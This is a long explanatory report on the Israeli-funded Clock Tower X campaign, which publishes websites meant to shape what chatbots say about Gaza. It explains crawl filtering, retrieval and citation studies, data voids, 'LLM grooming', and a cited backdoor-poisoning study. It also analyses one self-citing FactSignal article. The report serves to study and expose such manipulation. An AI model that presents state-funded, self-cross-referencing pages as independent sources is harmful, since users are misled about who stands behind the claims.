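# The Israeli-funded Clock Tower X campaign to influence what AI chatbots say about Gaza

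## How a web page can reach a chatbot's answer

On 28 July 2026, Drop Site News reported in *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* that Israel had a $46.5 million contract with Clock Tower X, a firm run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale. According to the report, the firm was using websites to influence what AI chatbots say about Gaza. The chatbots Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot cited those sites when the outlet asked them questions. Most of the sites drew only a few hundred human visitors a month.

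Contracts can settle whether Israel paid for the campaign. Anyone can check whether chatbots cite the campaign's sites by asking questions and looking at the links. It is much harder to establish whether the sites changed the answers, because of the way a chatbot produces an answer.

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity run on large language models (LLMs), which learn to produce text by processing large amounts of it. A web page can affect a chatbot's answers in two ways. The model can learn from the page during training, before its developer releases it. The chatbot can also read the page when it searches the web to answer a user's question, which is called retrieval.

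To illustrate both, suppose a state-funded group launches a website in March 2026 and posts an article titled "Do American farms benefit from Israeli irrigation research?" The article argues at some length that they do, and the group hopes chatbots will say so too.

### Training

For the irrigation page to matter in training, a crawler has to find it. A crawler is a program that follows links and saves copies of pages. The best-known public collection belongs to Common Crawl, an American non-profit founded in 2007. It gives its archive away and adds a new instalment about once a month. The October 2026 instalment holds 2.16 billion pages. A Mozilla Foundation study found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of this data. Developers also use other suppliers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a stock of 245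 billion raw pages, some from Common Crawl and some from third-party providers, so a page missing from Common Crawl may still reach a model.

The archive is a sample of the web. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the crawler generally saves a random sample of a site's pages, uses any sitemap (a list of addresses supplied by the site's owner) and skips sites whose owners opt out. It gives priority to pages near the centre of the web's link network, which puts a new site that nobody links to at a disadvantage. It also revisits unchanged pages less and less often, as Common Crawl (2026) explained in July, so one month's archive can lack a page that an earlier one holds.

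Common Crawl's crawler also misses text that a page loads with JavaScript, which it does not run. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by DFRLab, a research unit of the Washington think tank Atlantic Council, looked for articles from Glassbridge, a network of pro-China websites. The archived copies that the researchers checked contained no article text because those sites load it with JavaScript.

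Even if the crawler saves the whole irrigation page, developers then discard most of what they have collected. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model of the same name from the Allen Institute for AI, documents this in unusual detail and gives the following counts for the model's web pages.

| Step | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Text from 104 Common Crawl archives | 252.6 billion |
| Filters for spam, adult sites, length, odd symbols, repetition and language | 38.8 billion |
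| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of passages repeated across pages | 9.7 billion |
| Final training mix, after selection by topic and quality | 3.15 billion |

The overall drop overstates the chance that any one page is removed, because the first figure counts a page once for every crawl that saved it. The irrigation page could still be removed at several of these steps. It might be too short or contain a phrase on the spam list. If the group had posted the same text on five sister sites, the near-copy step would keep only the most recently crawled version.

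None of the listed steps checks whether a page is true or who paid for it. The Olmo developers scored quality with a classifier whose examples of good text included explanations for lay readers, so clearly written advocacy could score well. Some developers do screen by source. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers excluded domains under EU sanctions, including the pro-Russian Pravda network. They knew of no earlier model whose developers had filtered out state propaganda in this way.

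If the irrigation page survives, training adjusts billions of the model's internal numbers so that it predicts the page's text better. The model does not keep a copy of the page labeled with its web address. A user who later asks about Israeli irrigation research might get a slightly more favorable answer with no link to the page, and neither the user nor the developer could normally trace the difference back to it.

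A new web page takes time to reach users through a model's training data. Olmo 3's web data stopped at the end of 2024, and the paper describing the model is from December 2025. On a similar schedule, a page from March 2026 would reach users in early 2027. The Clock Tower sites date from October 2025, so they are too recent to be in the training data of any model with Olmo 3's cutoff, though other developers may work faster.

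DFRLab's audit also shows that archiving and learning are only loosely connected. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model, the opening of a known article and checked whether it continued word for word. It reproduced almost all of an article by the Russian state outlet RT about biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times in 2023. Common Crawl also held nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, another Russian operation, but the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of that material. The test is strict, because a model may pick up a claim or a tone from text that it cannot recite. The second result therefore does not rule out a fainter influence. The first result shows that the RT article got through Meta's filters, but not that a chatbot would repeat it to someone asking an ordinary question.

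### Retrieval

A chatbot can retrieve a web page without a new model being trained. Once its search system has indexed the irrigation page, the page can appear in an answer the same day.

If a user asks ChatGPT whether Israeli irrigation research has done anything for American farms, the chatbot may answer from its training without searching, and then the page cannot reach the answer through search. If it does search, it first rewrites the question. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded how four ChatGPT settings handled up to 80 questions between March and July 2026. In the two settings they studied most closely, no recorded run searched for the user's exact words, and most of the questions in Chinese led to searches in English only.

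The search system then returns candidate pages, and the chatbot writes an answer with links to some of them. With GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast setting, Jiang and colleagues counted on average 1.45 searches, 23 main candidate pages and 6.5 cited pages per answer. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which takes longer, ran almost 12 searches and found 74 main candidates, but cited only about 8 pages. The irrigation page can therefore go uncited because the rewritten search misses it, or because the chatbot finds it but cites other pages. The user sees no link to it in either case, though the page might still have influenced the answer if the chatbot found it.

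A chatbot is much more likely to cite pages near the top of the list it retrieves. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, put 651 questions about American home internet to a small ChatGPT model through OpenAI's programming interface. The model consulted 26 pages per question and cited 3. It cited 43.8% of the pages at the top of its list and 3.5% of those in places 11 to 20. Of the pages it retrieved, 97% were missing from Google's top 50 results for the same searches. These were commercial questions, and the results may differ for political ones. But if the pattern holds, a site with few visitors and a poor Google ranking could still reach chatbot users.

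Results also vary widely between attempts. When Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 Instant the same question twenty times, 44.5% of the candidate pages came up only once, and fewer than 8% came up in at least fourteen runs. A screenshot of one answer can therefore show that a chatbot cited the irrigation page once, but it is weak evidence of whether chatbots usually cite the page or ignore it.

### What a citation means

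A citation is a link that a chatbot gives as a source for its answer. Chen and Koudas checked 22,315 addresses that ChatGPT cited and found that the model's own search had returned all of them, so a ChatGPT citation is good evidence that the model retrieved the page. It is much weaker evidence that the page affected the answer.

In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, Martinez (2026) notes that a chatbot can cite a source without using it, or paraphrase a source without linking to it. An experiment in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) shows how the first can happen. The researchers pasted four words into passages otherwise unrelated to a claim, then counted how often the model cited the altered passage in support of it. The model did so in 10.7% of cases across four datasets, with rates between 2.9% and 14.8%. It had evidently attached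 those citations to claims it drew from elsewhere.

A chatbot's answer may also lack links to its sources. In October 2026 the Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit that studies disinformation online, published *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, a test of two chatbot models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. The paper describes two ways in which Claude searched the web, only one of which produced citations. The researchers had to read the answers to work out which sources lay behind them.

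Testing whether the irrigation page changed an answer requires asking the question many times with the page in the search results and many times without it, then comparing the answers. Martinez recommends this kind of paired test. Researchers can run it on a model when they supply the sources themselves, but outsiders can seldom run it on a commercial chatbot because they do not control its search results. Without the test, they cannot tell whether a chatbot that answered "yes" and cited the irrigation page would have answered "yes" anyway, based on its training or the other twenty pages on the list.

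### Why little-covered questions are easier to influence

A chatbot that searches for news of the war in Gaza has thousands of pages to choose from, many of them from large news organisations. A new site has to displace some of these to be read at all, and even then the chatbot reads it alongside the others. The model's training data also included a great deal about the war. By contrast, there may be only a handful of pages on the benefits of Israeli irrigation research to American farms, and the model may have learned almost nothing about the subject in training. Researchers call such a gap a data void, and one article written to fill it can supply most of the information available to the chatbot.

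Chen and Koudas measured something similar in commerce. They compared large internet providers with small, little-known software firms, which the ChatGPT model could rarely name without searching. The odds that an answer named a small firm were about 40 times higher when it cited an outside page that mentioned the firm, compared with about 4 times higher for the large providers. These are associations, but they fit the idea that a retrieved page matters most when the model has little other information.

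In a political example from GDI's test, researchers asked Mistral and Claude whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. They judged the claim false, and only Russian state-aligned outlets had covered it. Mistral's answers ranged from a flat yes to a statement that no evidence existed. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defence and reported finding no independent confirmation. Over the whole test, both models repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers. GDI built its questions from known data voids, where such claims are more likely to reach an answer, so the figure should not be applied to chatbot answers in general.

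The chance that a campaign's page reaches a chatbot's answer therefore depends largely on how narrow the question is. Gaza is heavily reported, but few outlets have addressed some of the narrower questions about it. A campaign can also write pages for questions that hardly anyone else has thought to ask.

### Optimisation, grooming and poisoning

Generative engine optimisation means writing and formatting web pages so that chatbots are more likely to retrieve and cite them. It is an ordinary commercial trade that succeeds search engine optimisation, which companies have long bought to climb Google's rankings. Its sellers often promise gains of "up to 40%". Martinez traces that number to an experiment in which researchers gave a model five pages, one of them optimised, and measured how much of the answer drew on a page. The experiment did not test whether a chatbot would find the page on the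 open web. In the studies he reviewed, no technique had a consistent effect across chatbots on whether a page was found. Chen and Koudas found, however, that pages whose titles and paragraphs closely matched people's questions were cited more often than other pages on the same website. Popular techniques such as question-and-answer blocks and summary boxes showed no reliable benefit.

LLM grooming means publishing material to shift language models' output. DFRLab credits the phrase to the American Sunlight Project, a research group that applied it to the Pravda network. That network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently mainly to get them into training data. Grooming and optimisation can use the same techniques. Martinez proposes separating legitimate work from manipulation by asking whether the content is truthful, whether its origin is disclosed and whether it contains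 hidden instructions to the model. The irrigation page might be acceptable by that test if its facts were right and its funding disclosed.

In security research, data poisoning means adding harmful examples to training data to change how a model behaves. DFRLab and Drop Site News cite a 2025 study by Anthropic and two British institutes, in which about 250 malicious documents were enough to create a "backdoor" in a model. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular phrase triggers a change. Ordinary text neither teaches nor contradicts such a trigger, but an article about Gaza competes with an enormous amount of other writing on the subject. The 250 figure is therefore no guide to how many articles would change a chatbot's account of the war.

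News reports often use "grooming" and "poisoning" interchangeably. Drop Site News calls Parscale's aim of influencing AI "LLM poisoning", and DFRLab uses both "AI poisoning" and "LLM grooming" for the same activity. This loose usage makes it easy to mistake findings about backdoors for findings about persuasion. It also obscures the difference between retrieval and training, since a page that a chatbot retrieves today has not poisoned any training data.

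### The Foreign Agents Registration Act

The public can trace the campaign's funding through public filings required by the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), a 1938 US law. People and firms that do political or public relations work in the United States for a foreign government or other foreign client must register with the Justice Department, file their contracts, and report their activities, income and spending every six months. Diplomats and some others are exempt. Material that registrants distribute for the client must carry a conspicuous statement of who is behind it. Drop Site News reported that a line at the bottom of the Clock Tower sites names Clock Tower X as the distributor, acting "on behalf of the State of Israel". Someone who reads only a chatbot's answer will not see that line unless the chatbot includes it.

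## September to December 2025: Israel hires Clock Tower X

Brad Parscale registered Clock Tower X with the Justice Department on 18 September 2025 for a $6 million contract due to end on 31 December. Most of the work was advertising and social media content for young Americans, but one clause concerned chatbots.

### Why Israel wanted the work

In July 2025, Gallup found that only 9% of Americans aged 18 to 34 supported Israel's military action in Gaza. Responsible Statecraft, the online magazine of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favors a less interventionist foreign policy, cited the figure when it broke the story of the contract. Israel's Foreign Ministry had also received results from its own pollster, the American firm Stagwell Global. They were better for Israel than those of other surveys, but 47% of the Americans polled believed that Israel was committing genocide.

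In a September poll by the New York Times and Siena College, most Americans opposed sending Israel more economic and military aid, a sharp reversal since October 2023, according to Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel*. Forty percent of respondents thought Israel was deliberately targeting civilians, nearly double the 2023 share, according to *ChatGPT and churches* (2025) in The New Region, a news site in Iraqi Kurdistan.

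Israel was also losing support among Republicans. The New Region cites Pew surveys in which roughly half of Republicans under 50 held an unfavorable opinion of Israel. Axios reported that Charlie Kirk, an activist with a large following among young conservatives, wrote to the Israeli government before his assassination in September that Israel was "losing the information war". This loss of support may help explain why Israel hired a firm with close ties to Trump.

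In late September, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told a group of pro-Israel influencers in New York that social media had become Israel's most important weapon. On 5 December, his finance and foreign ministers presented a 2026 budget that included 2.35 billion shekels, about $750 million, for public advocacy abroad.

Before hiring Clock Tower X, the Foreign Ministry agreed in April 2025 to pay $600,000 to SKDKnickerbocker (SKDK), an American public relations firm close to the Democratic Party. On 15 September the news site Sludge reported that SKDK had planned to use automated accounts to flood TikTok, Instagram and YouTube with pro-Israel posts. In a follow-up report for Sludge, *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT*, Shaw (2025) wrote that SKDK denied carrying out the bot work.

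It is unclear why SKDK's contract ended. The firm told Politico only that the work "had run its course". Shaw and Ynet's *Israel to spend over half a billion shekels* both link the end to the backlash over the bots. But Responsible Statecraft reported that Clock Tower X drafted its contract on 27 August and that SKDK deregistered two days later. If those dates are right, both events came more than two weeks before Sludge published its investigation.

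### From the Foreign Ministry to Clock Tower X

Israel hired Clock Tower X through intermediaries. The Foreign Ministry worked through the Israeli Government Advertising Agency, which used the French advertising group Havas. Havas Media Germany, the group's branch in Frankfurt, then contracted with Clock Tower X, a new company in Medina, Ohio. Havas already had a long relationship with Israel and had promoted tourism to the country in the United States.

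The filings still identify Israel as the client. On one registration form, Parscale ticked a box confirming that a foreign government supervised Havas and gave that government's name as the "State of Israel", according to Mediaite's *Former Trump Campaign Manager Registers as Foreign Agent for Israel*. The U.S. Department of Justice lists the client as "State of Israel via Havas Media Germany GmbH". Clock Tower X (2026) described its work as support for Havas's "engagement by the State of Israel" in a June update to its registration. Parscale signed that update under penalty of perjury. He has not disputed this account, and he defended the contract as fully disclosed when asked about it for the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*.

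The Israeli official listed as the firm's contact was Eran Shayovich, chief of staff at the Foreign Ministry. According to his LinkedIn profile, he led a campaign called "project 545" to strengthen Israel's "strategic communication and public diplomacy". Ynet, which spells his name Shiovitz, explains that the number refers to the 545 million shekels, about $145 million, that the government had set aside for public diplomacy in 2025. The money was for public diplomacy in general, although Ynet claimed in its headline that Israel was spending it on "turning ChatGPT into public diplomacy tool". The Clock Tower X contract was worth about 4% of that budget, and the chatbot work was only one part of the contract.

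Parscale is the sole owner of Clock Tower X. He directed digital media for Trump's 2016 campaign, for which he hired the data firm Cambridge Analytica. He then managed the 2020 campaign for more than two years until Bill Stepien replaced him. In January 2025 Salem Media Group (2025) announced that it had appointed him chief strategy officer. Salem is a conservative Christian broadcaster with a large radio network and websites such as RedState and PJ Media. In April it said that Donald Trump Jr. and Lara Trump were significant shareholders.

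Reports differ on when Israel hired the firm. The Washington Examiner and Sludge's *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (2026) both give August 2025, while The New Region gives September. The August date is probably that of the draft, and the September date that of the signed contract. YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan* (2026) puts the signing on 8 September, but the article has no named author and its publisher acknowledges using Claude to research and draft it, so the date needs other support. Parscale's registration under FARA slightly supports it. An agent must register within ten days of becoming one, and he registered exactly ten days after 8 September. If the contract had taken effect on 27 August, he would have been twelve days late.

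Havas took on two other new firms for Israel that autumn. Show Faith by Works, a San Diego company, registered on 27 September, according to Poulson's *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*. It planned to send pro-Israel advertising to the phones of people attending 25,000 churches in four western states. The Preamble's *Israel Is Marketing Itself to US Evangelicals* puts its budget at $4.1 million over five months, while The New Arab's *Israel funds AI, church and VR propaganda campaigns to rebuild US support* gives $3 million. Bridges Partners, which two Israeli strategists had founded in Delaware in June, could receive up to $900,000 to recruit and pay social media influencers under the name "Esther Project". Shaw put the three firms' contracts at a total of at least $10 million, so Clock Tower X had the largest share.

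### What the contract required

The contract's statement of work listed the tasks that Clock Tower X had to perform. The table below combines the terms reported by Responsible Statecraft, Shaw and the Washington Examiner.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Opening research | A report on culture, demographics and sentiment within 30 days |
| Core pieces | At least 100 a month, as video, graphics, audio or text |
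| Variants of those pieces | 5,000 a month |
| Audience | At least 80% of content tailored to Gen Z |
| Paid advertising | At least 50 million impressions a month, at an average cost below $2 per thousand |
| Search engines | Monthly optimisation campaigns, with software called MarketBrew AI |
| Chatbots | Websites and content to produce "GPT framing results" |
| Salem | Messages in Salem's outlets and "aligned distribution channels" |
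| Measure of success | "Sentiment movement" among the people reached |

Havas was to pay $1.5 million a month for four months, and Clock Tower X was to add matching funds. In late December a new filing raised the contract's value to $9 million.

The stated purpose was to "develop and execute a nationwide campaign in the United States to combat antisemitism". Responsible Statecraft noted that the contract gave little detail about the campaign's messages. Americans disagree about when criticism of Israel becomes antisemitic, so a campaign against antisemitism could mean anything from teaching people about attacks on synagogues to defending the war in Gaza. Several of the websites Clock Tower X later launched promote trade, technology or the military alliance, subjects with no obvious connection to antisemitism. Even so, Clock Tower X's official description of the campaign was almost unchanged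 in June 2026.

The content quotas work out to 50 variants for every core piece. A variant might be a shorter cut of a video or the same graphic with a different caption. The contract required 80% of the content to suit Gen Z, people born from about the late 1990s to the early 2010s, so the campaign focused on TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and podcasts. The contract was therefore mainly a plan to show many short pieces to young people.

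An impression is a single appearance of an advert or post on someone's screen, whether or not the person pays attention to it. Ynet called the target of 50 million a month unusually high for a social media campaign. But at the contract's price limit, 50 million impressions would cost at most $100,000, or about 7% of Havas's monthly payment. That would have left Clock Tower X most of the money for other work or much more advertising.

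MarketBrew AI helps website owners adapt their pages to the ranking systems of search engines such as Google and Bing. Clock Tower X was to use it to "improve the visibility and ranking of relevant narratives". Better search rankings might also make chatbots more likely to use a page, but the benefit could be small, because Chen and Koudas found little overlap between ChatGPT's sources and Google's top results.

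The Salem clause required Parscale's own firm to place Israel's messages in the outlets of a company where he was a senior executive. Responsible Statecraft asked Salem whether Clock Tower X would pay for the placements and how they would work, but Salem did not respond. Axios could not establish what form the messages would take. Salem's websites might also have helped the chatbot work, because an established site such as RedState already has the incoming links that help crawlers find a page, but the reported terms do not connect the sites to that work.

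"Sentiment movement" means a change in people's attitudes. It is a harder standard to meet than impressions, which an advertiser can buy. To measure it, Clock Tower X would have needed to survey people who had seen the campaign and similar people who had not. The standard applied to the campaign's human audience, so Clock Tower X could have met it without changing any chatbot's answers.

### The chatbot clause

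The table describes the chatbot work only as "deployment of websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Nearly every other task in the table comes with a number, a deadline, or a named tool or outlet, but this one does not. The reported terms also don't price it separately, so the $6 million does not show how much Israel spent on influencing chatbots in 2025.

"GPT" stands for generative pre-trained transformer, a type of language model. OpenAI uses the letters in its product names, and many people use them loosely for any chatbot, so the clause could refer to ChatGPT alone or to its competitors as well. Parscale later confirmed to the Washington Examiner that he was trying to influence chatbots including ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which supports the broader reading.

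"Framing" is a vaguer term. It means presenting a subject in a way that favors a particular view, for instance by describing American aid to Israel as an investment that creates jobs in the United States. The clause does not specify which subjects Clock Tower X was supposed to frame or which view to favor. "Results" is equally vague. Havas could have asked for a set of test questions and a record of how chatbots answered them before and after the websites went up. Without something like that, Clock Tower X could show that it had deployed the websites, but Havas would have had no agreed way to judge whether they had worked.

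The clause also leaves open whether the websites were to reach chatbots through training or through retrieval. The length of the contract makes retrieval more plausible. On Olmo 3's schedule, a page published in October 2025 would not affect a new model until the autumn of 2026, long after the contract ended in December 2025. A chatbot could retrieve the same page within days. The contract's drafters may still have hoped for both routes, or may not have distinguished between them.

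The wording shows that Israel paid to try to influence what chatbots tell people, but it gives no evidence that any chatbot cited the websites or changed its answers.

### How the press first read it

Early reports mostly took the clause to be about training. At the end of September, Responsible Statecraft explained that models such as ChatGPT learn from huge amounts of online data, and that Clock Tower X would create websites to influence how those models frame topics. Axios wrote more tentatively that the websites were "seemingly to create new data for AI models to train on".

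Coverage soon became less cautious. The New Arab's headline of 30 September, *Israel hires new firm to create content, train ChatGPT* (2025), presented training ChatGPT as part of the firm's job. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' human rights records, makes the same claim in *Clock Tower X allegedly hired by Israeli government to create 'pro-Israel' content*. The New Arab's headline suggested far more control than Clock Tower X had, because OpenAI trains ChatGPT and an outside firm can only publish material and hope that OpenAI collects it.

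Ynet also mentioned training data but compared the plan to search engine optimisation. It quoted Gadi Evron, the head of an Israeli AI security company, who described generative engine optimisation as a way to map "which sources influence AI responses". The comparison to search optimisation fits the contract better than the mention of training data does, because the contract also required monthly search optimisation. In November, the Israeli newspaper Haaretz called the search and AI work together a "Search and Language Operation", according to The New Arab.

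Haaretz also called the plan the first known attempt by a state to manipulate chatbot outputs, which is doubtful because the pro-Russian Pravda network had apparently tried the same thing in 2024. The New Region more cautiously called the contract potentially the first "documented attempt" by a foreign government. Researchers had to infer the Pravda network's purpose from its behavior, whereas Parscale had stated the aim of Israel's plan in a filing with the Justice Department.

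In October the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre asked six companies to comment on the reports and explain how they guarded against manipulation. TikTok replied, but OpenAI, Havas, Meta, Market Brew and Alphabet, the owner of Google and YouTube, did not.

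## October 2025 to July 2026: the websites

Clock Tower X launched the campaign's first website in October 2025 and was running at least eleven by spring 2026. Most have invented names, such as Allyvia and Justorium, that would suit a think tank or a charity. FARA requires the firm to file copies of what it distributes, so anyone can read many of the articles in the Justice Department's online records.

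### The eleven sites

Reports put the number of sites at nine, ten or eleven, partly because they count different things. Early in 2026 Poulson listed nine brands, one of which, Allies for Peace, is a video channel, not a website. His list omits Cognitura and Compassion Pulse, although both were already publishing. Clock Tower X's *Why Dismantling Terror Networks Matters* (2025) was on Cognitura by 22 December, and its *Aid Convoys and Civilian Protection* (2025) was on Compassion Pulse a week later. In the spring the Washington Examiner counted eleven websites, including those two and a new one called Truth About Iran. Drop Site News reported ten in July, probably because it left out Truth About Iran.

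The table gives the theme of each site and a typical piece from it.

| Site | Theme | Typical piece | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allyvia | What the alliance with Israel does for Americans | An article on state bills to call the West Bank "Judea and Samaria" | Clock Tower X |
| Culturavia | Shared religion and culture | "Why Palestinianism Conflicts With Christian Moral Teaching" | Poulson |
| Econora | Trade and investment | An article on Iran's attacks on merchant ships | Clock Tower X |
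| Innovascope | Technology | Homepage text on progress "from startups to medical breakthroughs" | Poulson |
| PaxPoint | Israel's pursuit of peace | "Israel's Historic Gas Deal with Egypt" | Poulson |
| Justorium | International law | "How Wikipedia is Being Manipulated" | Poulson |
| FactSignal | Fact-checking | "Is Israel Aiming for Permanent Control Over Gaza?" | Clock Tower X |
| Feeding You Fiction | Fact-checking, mostly on video | Videos answering Israel's critics | Poulson |
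| Compassion Pulse | The human cost of war | "Aid Convoys and Civilian Protection" | Clock Tower X |
| Cognitura | How radical groups recruit | "Why Dismantling Terror Networks Matters" | Clock Tower X |
| Truth About Iran | Criticism of Iran | An email on the danger from Iran | Clock Tower X |

The sites follow their themes loosely. Allyvia is meant to show how the alliance "directly benefits Americans", but it also published Clock Tower X's *Fire at a Church in Jenin Highlights a Repeated Pattern of Pressure* (2025), which blames "Muslim extremists" for the shrinking number of Christians in Palestinian areas. In July 2026, Culturavia published an article, filed by Clock Tower X, that contrasts the persecution of Christians elsewhere in the Middle East with the growth of Israel's Christian population. Both pieces would suit churchgoing conservatives, among whom Israel was losing support.

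Other articles have little to do with the conflict. One that Clock Tower X filed in August praises Israel's young population and its technology companies, and says the companies' founders seldom make things that are merely "nice to have". Few news organisations would write that article, so it has less competition in a chatbot's search results than articles about the war.

### How the sites present themselves

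Each site has its own name, design and stated mission, and the Washington Examiner found that they looked like independent organisations at first glance. FactSignal's masthead describes it as a "Global Intelligence Hub", and its stated mission is "to restore clarity through credible sourcing and verifiable facts". Cognitura's masthead, in a copy filed by Clock Tower X, reads "Research & Education Platform". Nine of the eleven sites have .org addresses, which many people associate with non-profits, although anyone can register one.

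The sites disclose in their footers that they are distributed by "Clock Tower X LLC on behalf of the State of Israel" and refer readers to the Justice Department for additional information. The footers also link the sites to one another. In July 2026, FactSignal's footer linked to eight sister sites, all those in the table except Feeding You Fiction and Truth About Iran, and included the phrase "Friends for Peace".

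### Writers and output

The sites do not appear to name their writers. Allyvia credits its article on the Jenin fire to "Allyvia", and FactSignal's author archive is under the name "factsignal". Most of the people on the account came from Convergence Media, a political consultancy led by Mike Shields, a longtime ally of Parscale. Responsible Statecraft reported in *Trump pal funneled millions of Israeli gov’t cash into US media* that 14 of Clock Tower X's 18 team members were on Convergence's staff, while the Washington Examiner wrote of "scores of staff" from the consultancy. Responsible Statecraft's figure is more precise, but the team was changing. The U.S. Department of Justice lists eight people who registered individually to work for Clock Tower X between 18 May and 31 July 2026.

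The total number of articles the websites produced is unclear. Drop Site News counted hundreds of blog posts between October and July. The Washington Examiner found hundreds of pages' worth of articles from the first weeks of the Iran war alone. In July 2026 the firm filed material with the Justice Department 16 times, usually every second day, which fits FARA's rule that agents must file within 48 hours of distributing something. But one filing can hold several items. The main filing of 24 July contains a long FactSignal article and a Cognitura article about a Palestinian armed group, and Clock Tower X's filing of 28 July includes a calendar of scheduled social media posts.

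The contract required at least 100 core pieces a month, or about 1,000 over the ten months to July. That quota also covered video, graphics and audio, so counting the blog posts, which number in the hundreds, is not enough to determine whether Clock Tower X met it.

### Few visitors

According to Drop Site News, most of the sites averaged a few hundred unique visitors a month. Their social media pages also had small audiences. A copy filed by Clock Tower X shows that Justorium's Facebook page had three followers in early July 2026.

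The videos also had small audiences. Allies for Peace published on YouTube and, for a time, on the video site Rumble. When Poulson looked, its most popular video had about 8,900 views. It was a short clip about whether the Gaza updates in people's feeds were real, and it claimed to expose a propaganda network. The video at the center of Allyvia's homepage had 364 views. The Washington Examiner also found that the YouTube and Rumble channels had attracted few viewers. The 50 million monthly impressions in the contract would have had to come almost entirely from paid advertising and other accounts.

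Drop Site News concluded from the low traffic that the sites' main audience was "not even humans". The figures are compatible with that, because a website written for chatbots does not need human visitors, and a firm that cared mainly about readers would have had reason to change its approach after months of low traffic. But the sites could also have been meant for humans and failed to attract them, as new sites with no reputation often do. A count of human visitors also does not show how often crawlers and chatbots fetch the pages.

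The sites seem to have been meant for people as well as chatbots, although they reached few people. Several of their features only make sense for human readers. Econora's menu has a "Get Notified" button. In a page that Clock Tower X filed in March, Justorium's footer links to a "Support Israel Network" and to terms for mobile users. Allyvia's address was used to send emails, and the firm scheduled social media posts to go with the articles. One post for 27 July, apparently for Cognitura's account, warned that Hamas had turned from deadly attacks to spreading narratives "from within our own institutions".

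The better evidence that Clock Tower X wrote for machines comes from the firm itself. Parscale agreed to the contract's chatbot clause, and he told the Washington Examiner that accurate information in "search and AI systems" was critical because those systems shape public understanding. According to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026), his team found that AI platforms were most likely to pick up information with solid sources, a factual tone and a tight structure.

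### One article taken apart

On 24 July 2026, four days before Drop Site News published its report, FactSignal posted "Is Israel Aiming for Permanent Control Over Gaza? Exploring the Debate". Clock Tower X filed a copy the same day.

The title is a question someone might ask a chatbot. Below it, the article restates the question and gives a short summary labeled "Key takeaways", a label that recurs about ten times. Several later headings are also questions, such as "What led to Israel's initial control over Gaza in 1967?", each with a brief answer. Many sentences would make sense if a chatbot quoted them alone. One gives the date of Israel's withdrawal from Gaza, the number of settlements it dismantled (21) and the number of settlers it removed (about 8,000).

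The article also has dozens of links, and every one leads to a Clock Tower site. The figures for the withdrawal link to PaxPoint, and the death toll of the October 7 attack links to Justorium. Some sentences cite the sister sites by name, with "According to Justorium" introducing an explanation of the laws of war and "According to PaxPoint and other sources" introducing a claim that many Gazans want to leave. A reader who checked the references would find several organisations that appear to agree, but the same firm runs all of them for the same client.

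Many paragraphs begin with labels such as "Academic Research", "Expert Commentary" and "Legal Analysis", but the article names no academic or expert. Some links are wrong. "Oslo Accords" links to FactSignal's terms for mobile users, and "Sinai Peninsula" links to an article about an Iranian leader's daughter. Software that attaches links to keywords or a careless editor could have made these mistakes.

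The article's tone is mostly even. It reports that critics call Israel's restrictions on Gaza collective punishment, and it describes Israeli opinion as divided. But it dismisses Israelis who oppose open-ended control as "a small minority" without citing a poll, and it calls the effects of the restrictions "inconveniences" when giving Israel's side. A chatbot summarising the article might repeat this slant without including anything a fact-checker could call false.

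All of these features are visible on the page, but it is an inference that Clock Tower X included them for chatbots. The team's remarks to Axios support that inference. However, website owners used question headings, summaries and internal links to rank higher on Google long before chatbots existed, and the contract also required ordinary search optimisation. Chen and Koudas's results suggest that the question in the title might help with chatbots, but that the summaries and question-and-answer parts probably would not.

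Structured data would be a clearer sign of writing for machines. It is code that tells software which part of a page is the title, the author, the date, or a question with its answer. The filed copies are printouts of the visible page, which doesn't display this code, so they cannot show whether FactSignal used it. Structured data is also common on commercial and news websites, so its presence would not by itself suggest that the site was written for chatbots.

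FactSignal's July article is unusual because it cites only its own network. In March, Clock Tower X filed a Cognitura list of Iranian attacks on Americans that links to the White House, Congress and CNN. Later that month it filed a FactSignal article on Iran and the Gulf states with numbered footnotes to the Jerusalem Post and the Middle East Forum, an American think tank. On PaxPoint, Clock Tower X's *Promised Reform, Old Practice* (2026) gives numbered references for its claims that the Palestinian Authority still pays prisoners and the families of "martyrs". These three pieces are closer to the solidly sourced content that Parscale's team described.

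The articles share a layout that divides the text into short, labeled parts, but not all of them have questions for titles. Clock Tower X's *Globalize the Intifada* (2026), about a protest slogan, opens with a table of contents that lists headings such as "Key Takeaways" and the question "What Does 'Intifada' Mean?"

### Claims about Gaza

The Gaza articles defend Israel's conduct of the war and attack the people who report on it. According to Correio do Brasil's *Israel investe milhões para influenciar respostas de IA sobre Gaza* (2026), a Portuguese version of the Drop Site report, some FactSignal articles present killed journalists as Hamas terrorists and others reject the description of the war as genocide. FactSignal's July article links to web addresses that refer to "the big Gaza famine lie" and "the lies about civilian deaths", and to one that attributes the shortage of aid to problems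 of access, "not Israeli restrictions". These addresses are much blunter than the July article itself, which acknowledges that Israeli measures have had "major humanitarian consequences".

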